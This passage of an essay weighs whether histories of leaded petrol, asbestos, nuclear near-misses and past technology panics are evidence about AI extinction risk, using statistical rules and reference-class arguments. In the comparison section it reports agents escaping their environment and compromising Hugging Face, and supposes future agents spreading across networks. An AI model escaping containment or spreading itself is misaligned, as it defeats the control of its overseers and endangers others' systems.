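Lead companies also profited from delay. Ethyl lost nothing when lead built up in children's blood, whereas a steamboat owner lost the boat if its boiler burst. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. General Motors had been as committed to lead as anyone, but its commercial interest changed once it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and, a decade later, needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters.

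The damage also continues after people stop using the source.

| Source of harm | Early evidence or warning | Main limits on use | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1970s to 2021 | Permanent effects on people exposed as children; lead in soil |
| Asbestos | 1898 | Dust rules in 1931; bans mostly from the 1980s | Cancers decades later; fibres in old buildings |
| Fossil fuels | 1896 calculation; 1965 official warning | Partial, mostly since the 1990s | Carbon dioxide and warming that last for centuries |

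According to Chen and colleagues, lead from petrol still makes up about 30 to 40 percent of the lead in London's air because wind and traffic stir up old dust. A society can correct a harmful policy and still be unable to repair the damage it caused.

### "We dealt with them in the end"

A sceptic can reasonably reply that people eventually recognised all these harms and acted on them, and that none of them ended civilisation. If even these badly handled cases turned out tolerably, gradual change may be safer than the critics suggest.

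Leaded petrol best supports this reply. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 percent, and German researchers whose work Needleman and Gee include found that removing lead cost the economy very little, despite earlier fears. But the benefits went mainly to later generations, and luck played a part. In the same history, Nigel Haigh writes that European governments agreed on unleaded petrol in 1985 because British concern about children's health happened to coincide with German concern about dying forests. Germany wanted to protect its trees with catalytic converters, which did not tolerate lead. Haigh asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that did.

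The reply is only partly true for asbestos. Dozens of countries have banned it, but people exposed before the bans are still dying, and mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year. Neither asbestos nor leaded petrol was likely to destroy the institutions that eventually restricted it, so governments could ignore warnings for decades and still act later.

The reply is premature for fossil fuels. Governments have recognised the danger, and emissions have fallen in many rich countries, but the world released about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024, far more than when the climate treaty was signed. If emissions fell to zero, warming would roughly stop, but temperatures would stay high for centuries. How much damage people will have to live with still depends on how quickly they cut emissions.

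## What can a history without a final catastrophe show?

Lead, asbestos and coal did enormous damage, but neither they nor any invention has ended civilisation. Some sceptics treat this as strong evidence about AI. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists overpopulation, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes, "none of which ever occurred". He concludes that warnings about AI are wrong too.

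Some of Lewis's examples are weaker than they look. He mentions a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and compares this with a Covid-19 death toll of 7 million. That is roughly the number of deaths governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat. Nuclear war has not happened since 1945 either, so on his own view a danger can be real even if the catastrophe has not occurred.

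Still, a long run without disaster is some evidence of safety, and statisticians can estimate how much.

### Fifty technologies and no catastrophe

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained a simple way to handle it, the "rule of three". Suppose that every trial carries the same probability *p* of disaster, and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance that *n* trials all pass without disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

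(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 percent upper limit. If *p* were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a dye that doctors inject before taking X-rays. The old dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new dye to 167 patients, and none has reacted. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. So the clean record does not show that the new dye is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse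 events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication.

Suppose people have introduced 50 major technologies and none has caused an existential catastrophe. The upper limit is then 3/50, or 6 percent per technology. An older rule, from Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the record, so the chance of disaster next time is 1/(*n* + 2). With 50 technologies, that is 1/52, or about 2 percent.

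The number 50 is only an illustration, but it shows which risks a clean record can rule out.

| If each technology's chance of ending civilisation were | The chance of 50 in a row without catastrophe would be |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

The record is strong evidence against a typical risk of 10 percent, but it hardly helps us choose between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, because a clean record is likely in both cases. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent, we would need a clean record across 3,000 technologies.

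Laplace's rule also starts from an odd assumption, that every value of *p* is equally likely before the count begins. This implies an even chance that most new technologies destroy the world. Winkler and colleagues compare it with two other starting assumptions that statisticians commonly regard as neutral. For 50 technologies, one gives an estimate of about 1 percent and the other gives zero. The choice of assumption can determine the estimate when there are no disasters to count, though it would barely matter if there were many.

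They recommend using what people already know. In the dye example, knowing the old dye's risk lowers the upper limit for the new dye's risk from 1.8 percent to 0.11 percent. Much of what we know about technologies is how they work. For example, people could tell from how bicycles work that they could not kill everyone, without needing a long safety record.

That knowledge also undermines the count of 50. Both rules assume that each case is a fair test of the same danger. If only three of the 50 technologies ever had a plausible way of ending civilisation, the other 47 are very weak evidence about the risk from a technology that does. With three trials the approximation 3/*n* no longer works, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent, and Laplace's rule gives 20 percent. Deciding which cases are fairly comparable with AI therefore matters more than the arithmetic.

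Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering count as successes in the record of 50, but their trials are not over, because people are still using and changing them.

### Histories that nobody observes

If an earlier technology or natural disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. People who look back will therefore always find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low.

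Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that some dangers look rarer than they are because people can only study the past of a planet where people survived. Their main concern is natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption in a given period, about 500 would have one. If only one eruption in ten left survivors, 50 of those planets would still have people, as would the 500 without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would then have traces of an eruption in their rocks. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times higher than that record suggests.

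The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If a type of eruption always kills everyone, survivors will find none in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They recommend evidence that does not depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path instead of relying only on craters.

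The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the arithmetic about the 1,000 planets, which shows what survivors will see when the risk is already known. But he says that we need to do the reverse and infer the risk from what we see, and that our survival is itself evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, and a million safer ones, where it is one in eleven. On both, one eruption in ten leaves survivors. After eleven periods, about 540 of the dangerous planets and 38,600 of the safer ones have people on them who find exactly one eruption in their past. The dangerous planets are so few because they needed extraordinary luck to have only one eruption. Someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods is therefore about 70 times as likely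 to live on a safer planet, where the observed frequency matches the true risk, as on a dangerous one.

One could object that this example assumes both kinds of planet exist. If every planet were dangerous, the only people left to ask would still be the lucky ones. Thomas answers with a story about a Martian named Jill, who faces no danger from eruptions on Earth. She studies Earth's history and concludes, as any statistician would, that the risk is close to the observed frequency. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same facts, except that he also knows he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why this should make Jack's estimate differ from Jill's.

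Thomas also explains why the familiar comparison with survivorship bias can mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher instead chose ten young people on that diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence that the diet helps. He thinks humanity's survival is more like the second case.

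His argument seems stronger, though it depends on disputed views about how to reason from one's own existence. It allows the absence of a final catastrophe to count as ordinary evidence, but it doesn't lengthen the record. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers rarely cause extinction. It is not evidence that a technology is safe if that technology did not exist for nearly all of that time.

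### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

This problem largely doesn't affect the record of nuclear weapons, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave some people to write about it. We could therefore have seen nuclear weapons used in war again after August 1945, but we haven't. People still disagree about what their absence from war since then means.

In a 1960 address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said that governments could either accept some risk and limit nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, or see the arms race accelerate and more countries join it. If the race continued, he said, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years at most, and it was a certainty that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off".

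China tested its first bomb in 1964, as Snow had expected. The year before, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop all tests except those underground. But underground testing continued and the superpowers kept building weapons, so it is hard to defend Snow by saying that the agreement met his condition. Most of what he feared happened, but the explosions did not come by the date he gave, so his forecast was badly overconfident.

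Snow also argued more generally that if enough states have enough weapons, some will eventually go off through accident, folly or madness. This argument sets no deadline, so the record since 1960 is much weaker evidence against it. Someone who had put the risk at 10 percent per decade would have given the world about an even chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear attack.

The rule of three gives a similar result. After 81 years without an attack, the upper limit on the annual risk is about 3.7 percent. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of no attack in those 81 years, and the chance of at least one over the next hundred years would be 63 percent.

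Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer who studies nuclear risk, suggests a way to get more information from the same years. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that landed on tails. If the coin fell flat every time, that suggests it strongly favours tails. If it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads was a real possibility. The coin teetered during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone adds about half a percent a year to the risk when averaged over the whole period, though his figure was a guess and not every war would have become nuclear.

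In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, a training tape caused American systems to warn of a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet system falsely detected American missiles. In 1995, Russia mistook the launch of a research rocket for a possible attack.

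The best-known case happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the US Navy was dropping depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. According to Nautilus, two of the submarine's three senior officers thought an American assault had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) adds that all four Soviet submarines on the mission had authority to launch without asking headquarters.

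People explain the lack of nuclear war in three main ways. The first is that the weapons make war between nuclear powers too frightening to start. The think tank Defense Priorities takes this view and adds that a strong taboo against using them has developed. Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that eight more states have built the bomb since 1945, and that nuclear powers have gone through many crises and even wars without using it.

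Others credit good management. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war.

Lewis and colleagues emphasize luck more. They argue that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions, so the outcome does not show that the system worked. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, credited "plain dumb luck".

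Fear of war cannot fully explain why the false warnings did not lead to one. It discourages leaders from attacking, but it does not prevent a chip from failing, and an officer who believes that missiles are on their way may fear waiting more than launching. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the alarms against other sensors and found no attack, which supports Tertrais's argument. The submarine incident is better evidence for luck, because Arkhipov could have sailed on one of the other three submarines. But the story relies on a few people's memories, and historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

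Even if the Chatham House list is right and people handled all 13 incidents successfully, that would not prove that the next one will end well. If each incident had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 51 percent chance of getting through all of them. We also know little about incidents in China or North Korea, so the list may be incomplete. But if Tertrais is right that most of these events were never close to nuclear use, 5 percent is far too high.

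Which explanation governments accept affects what they do next. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House authors, warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Leaders who credit their own skill for an outcome that was partly due to luck may take greater risks in the next crisis.

### When the safety argument is wrong

When a record is too short to show how likely a disaster is, people can turn to scientific arguments about how one would happen. These can give far lower probabilities than a count of past cases could. Physicists used one to rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. But an argument like this may contain a mistake.

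Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The total probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is right. Suppose this is one in a billion, but a reader thinks the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the reader's two estimates gives the second part of the formula, one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

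A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb released 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

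Their main example is the particle collider, a machine that smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that high-energy particles from space have collided for billions of years without destroying the stars we can see. But the study's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the study reported.

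Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the study had treated our survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can make that observation. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Thomas's criticism of the anthropic shadow also applies to their work, so the original study may have been right on this point. Either way, experts disagreed about a basic step in the argument years after the machine was switched on.

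The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a much larger machine, raised a similar fear about black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments against it, each a backup in case another failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and particles from space would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without doing harm. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

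According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number as an overall estimate. Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments but wanted more work done before the collider started. Suppose that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and that destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety case had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent.

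The weakest part of the method is that nobody knows how to estimate that last number. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, so someone who finds an error in the black hole study still has no particular reason to expect a black hole to swallow the Earth. The collider has now run for years without harm, but that is little evidence about whether the original risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

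The formula shows that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates of AI risk and lowers very high ones. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure of an argument that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and would put the chance at 5 percent if the argument were wrong. That reader should conclude that the risk is 0.5 percent, not zero. A reader who is 60 percent sure of an argument that catastrophe is 99 percent certain, and would also say 5 percent if it were wrong, should conclude that the risk is about 61 percent.

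### The cost of false alarms and missed warnings

People can decide whether to act on a warning without knowing whether it is true. They can compare what they would lose if they took a needless precaution with what they would lose if they ignored a real danger.

Suppose 5 of 100 warnings are true. Each precaution uses 1 unit of resources, and each true danger does damage worth 50 units if nobody acts. If the precautions always work, acting on every warning uses 100 units and prevents damage worth 250, so it is well worth doing even though 95 of the precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

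It would be better still to pick out the true warnings in advance, but mistakes are expensive. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Cost of precautions | Damage from missed warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all 100 warnings | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Act on all 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Act on 40, including 4 of the 5 true ones | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Act on 40, including 3 of the 5 true ones | 40 | 100 | 140 |

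A method that avoids 60 precautions but misses one true warning is only slightly better than acting on every warning, and if it misses two, it is worse.

A precaution is worth taking when the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the damage the precaution would prevent, is greater than the cost of the precaution. Here that means acting on any warning with more than a 2 percent chance of being true. So even if sceptics are right that most warnings are false, ignoring them can still be a mistake.

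Different numbers can reverse the result. If each precaution cost 3 units, acting on every warning would cost 300 and save 250. If precautions worked less than 40 percent of the time, they would not be worth even 1 unit each. Some precautions also do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did. The example leaves out the possibility that frequent false alarms make people ignore the next true one.

James Smith, who co-wrote the zero-numerator paper, faced a decision of this kind. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder was so rare that her result was probably wrong, even though the test was excellent. Winkler and colleagues put the chance that she had the disorder at 5.3 percent. When they used the upper limit from the rule of three as the false positive rate, the figure fell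 to 1.8 percent. Assuming the worst about the test seems cautious, but it made the danger to the child look smaller. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the best estimate and being open about the uncertainty.

The example of 100 warnings adds up gains and losses over a long series, so savings on false alarms can offset an occasional disaster. This doesn't work for an existential catastrophe, because if one of the five true dangers ends civilisation, there is no later round in which to recover the loss.

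### Can large stakes justify anything?

This way of reasoning would let anyone demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. If the damage from a true danger is 50 billion units instead of 50, a precaution that costs 1 unit is worth taking even when the chance of danger is only one in 50 billion. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However unlikely the man thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to outweigh his doubt.

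*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection to its principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. It replies that the objection hardly matters for AI, because people claim probabilities of disaster that are "very far from tiny".

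This is a good reply to someone who accepts those probabilities. It does not answer a sceptic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion, since a mugger could also claim a 10 percent chance. The claim needs support beyond the size of the disaster, such as a plausible account of how it would happen. The *Challenger* engineers had such an account, based on evidence that cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets.

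Ord and colleagues respond to the worry that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is completely safe. They reply that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out. This answer works for imaginary dangers with no mechanism, but not for those with a plausible mechanism and a very low probability. For these, independent safety arguments can reduce the remaining risk, though never to zero.

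Precautions can also risk very large losses. A long halt to AI research might delay cures for diseases, or leave the technology to a government that ignored the halt. Someone who multiplies small probabilities by huge losses has to do so for these outcomes too, and may find that the answer depends on guesses nobody can check. The calculation is easier for cheap measures, such as testing AI systems before release. A cheap test with a reasonable chance of finding a serious fault can be worth doing even without counting the risk that AI ends the world.

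## Which past technologies can AI fairly be compared with?

The simplest form of the false-alarm argument is that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless, so AI will be harmless too. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 says that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has made this comparison and the writer Daniel Jeffries has defended it.

### Coffee and chain reactions

In 2024 the American blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out why anyone finds the coffee argument convincing. He pointed out that the same form of reasoning can prove anything. For example, it would prove that AI is a fish, because someone once wrongly thought that halibut were not fish.

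Alexander tried to repair the argument. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they might mean that prophets of doom are always wrong, but the people who feared overpopulation and global cooling did not expect everyone to die, and events that kill millions do happen, such as the Second World War and AIDS.

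The false alarm about coffee may show only that worried people can be mistaken. This refutes anyone who is completely certain that AI will cause disaster, but few people are. One mistaken worry is not enough reason to expect that worries about AI are mistaken too.

The story might also remind people of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and video games, but they can just as easily think of neglected dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Treating a new alarm as another needless panic would be a useful rule of thumb if needless panics were more common than neglected dangers, but Alexander doubts that anyone has shown which are more common.

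His last attempt treats coffee as one small piece of evidence among many, just as good tanks might be one reason to expect Russia to win its war in Ukraine. How much we learn from the tanks depends on how the speaker chose that example. If a hundred factors matter in a war, each side is bound to be ahead on some, so we learn almost nothing when someone looks for a Russian advantage and finds tanks. We would learn slightly more if the speaker had picked a factor at random and found Russia ahead on it.

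Alexander then admitted that he had liked a similar argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tells the same story to suggest that AI is at a similar stage.

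Alexander took one expert's mistake about atoms as a warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible. But that mistake is no better as evidence than one mistake about coffee, and experts were right that perpetual motion was impossible. Alexander never found out why the coffee argument appeals to people, but his analysis shows that an example is very weak evidence if someone chose it because it fits their argument.

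### What a fair sample would show

The sceptic's best defence is that a fair sample of past fears would be real evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 50 percent of past warnings were false. If one warning picked at random turns out to be false, the chance that the higher figure is right rises from 50 to 64 percent. If ten picked at random are all false, the odds favour the higher figure by more than 350 to 1. But if a sceptic searches through hundreds of warnings and presents ten false ones, the odds should stay even, because ten would be easy to find in either case.

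To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out, rather than start from a list of alleged false alarms, as Hansen and Tickner did. They would also need to define a false alarm in advance, so that they did not count an averted danger as one or put an untested warning in either category.

A fair comparison would also have to account for how much harm people feared. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics Generative AI and Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes fears that record albums would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry. Even many false warnings of that sort would be little evidence about whether warnings of extinction are false.

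A sceptic can make a stronger argument from base rates (how often something has happened in the past) than from a list of panics. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that base rates help to show what is new about a case. People have developed many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the essay considers, so the fact that AI is a technology is not in itself a reason for alarm. Anyone who thinks AI is unusually dangerous has to name a feature that makes it so.

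This demand is fair, but it also applies to reassuring comparisons. *The technology bucket error* (2023) objects that "technology is not one thing". The good record of washing machines and vaccines is no reason to trust AI unless AI resembles them in some way that matters for safety.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and predictions based on different classes can differ. Suppose that 10 percent of drivers under 21 have an accident each year, but only 2 percent of people who drive a certain family car do. Both figures are correct, but they imply different risks for a 20-year-old who drives that car. An insurer can estimate the risk by looking at thousands of young people who drive it. If there had only ever been one such driver, the insurer would have to argue about whether age or the car matters more.

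AI can be compared with more than one class of past events, and the choice affects how risky it looks. No past technology has caused an existential catastrophe, but by the rule of three, fifty such cases would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 6% per technology, at 95% confidence. As a new kind of intelligence, AI might instead be compared with the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out.

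In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider past animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties. They conclude that human extinction from AI has no reference class. They grant, however, that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that history can still offer qualitative insights.

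The argument that no past events are similar enough to AI to support an estimate of its risk is directed at people who want governments to act on a figure such as 10 percent. It also counts against sceptics, because an estimate close to zero would need similar past events to support it too.

People often hide this choice of reference class behind the phrase "the outside view". The phrase originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at statistics for similar cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists other things people now call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

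Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because it may rest on few cases and weak similarities. He accepts analogies but objects to giving them the reputation that forecasters earned with proper statistics. Someone who says that, on the outside view, AI will be like electricity has picked an analogy and still has to explain why it is a good one.

### Comparing the candidates

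The table compares AI with five technologies on features that could affect how likely a catastrophe is or how well people could respond. Many entries are judgements that others might dispute.

| Technology | Did its builders warn? | Did prominent people say it could cause extinction? | Did they describe how the harm would happen? | Can people reverse the harm? | Can it spread or act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
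| Electricity | Some, about shocks and fires | No | Yes | Mostly, apart from deaths | No |
| The internet | Some, about security | Rarely | Yes, for attacks and fraud | Mostly | Worms can |
| Nuclear power | Yes, about reactor accidents | Rarely | Yes | Partly; land can stay contaminated for decades | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not after a large war | No |
| Engineered organisms | Yes | Rarely in the 1970s, more often now | Yes | Hard once an organism has spread | Yes, by reproducing |
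| AI | Yes | Yes | In outline, with disputed steps | Not if people lose control for good | Increasingly |

Electricity is a reasonable guide to how slowly factories reorganise, but it has almost none of the features that make people fear extinction from AI. The internet is a closer comparison because harmful programs can copy themselves across it.

Nuclear weapons are the past technology whose claimed dangers most resemble those claimed for AI. James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS calls them the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. If he is right, they are the only past technology in the most relevant comparison class. But a bomb needs rare materials and large factories. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that an AI model can spread cheaply once someone releases its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

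Engineered organisms are a better comparison for this ability to spread. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites Grace's study of Asilomar, which found that scientists there, like those who worry about AI, faced novel risks that were complicated to reason about. Unlike bacteria, however, AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks future agents might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks.

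None of these technologies matches AI in every respect, so the best comparison depends on the question. Makrehchi uses nuclear technology to think about risk, the Industrial Revolution for changes in work, and earlier computing for how products spread. This is sensible as long as nobody uses the reassuring part of one comparison to answer a question that belongs to another. For instance, the slow spread of electric motors doesn't show whether a copied AI model could be recalled.

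Another approach is to compare the warnings rather than the technologies. Few past warnings came from people in the field and also both predicted the end of humanity and described how it would happen. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a false alarm, as physicists could show by calculation. Nuclear war remains possible, and the fear of "grey goo", self-replicating nanomachines that consume all life, is untested. We cannot estimate a useful false-alarm rate from three cases with such different outcomes.

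### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most of the researchers she reviewed know that the two technologies differ. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has led governments to agree on its dangers.

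Hatz found that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. One use is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They propose that rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seizing dominance through superintelligent AI.

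Researchers also use nuclear history to learn what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union saw this as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies who got past the Manhattan Project's security, and argues that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety research.

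The nuclear analogy also makes radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. Governments once seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. That proposal failed, but it is a precedent for a similar one for AI.

These uses neither require nor produce an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her review does not test whether nuclear history is the best comparison. She repeats the warning that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone under different policies.

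A later paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gives three reasons for its nuclear analogy: nuclear weapons and military AI pose risks of similar size, nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Only the first reason is a similarity between the technologies. The other two are good reasons to teach with the example, but they do not make it a better basis for forecasting.

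### Warnings from the people who build AI

A common reply to the coffee argument is that leading coffee merchants never said coffee might kill everyone. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, though it does not mention extinction.

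Other warnings have been blunter. In September 2026, leading AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of possible human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Chivers also quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high".

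How much a warning from a technology's builders should change a reader's mind depends on how often builders warn about technologies that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe and thinks builders would warn about 80 percent of catastrophic technologies. If they would also warn about 20 percent of other technologies, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 4 percent. If they would warn about only 1 percent of the others, the estimate should rise to about 45 percent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

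Sceptics reply that experts are often wrong about their own fields. Rutherford underestimated what was possible, while the biologists who met at Asilomar overestimated the danger of accidents. Expert error is therefore a reason to distrust confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. Some AI experts must be badly wrong, because the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99 percent and LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

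Knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent.

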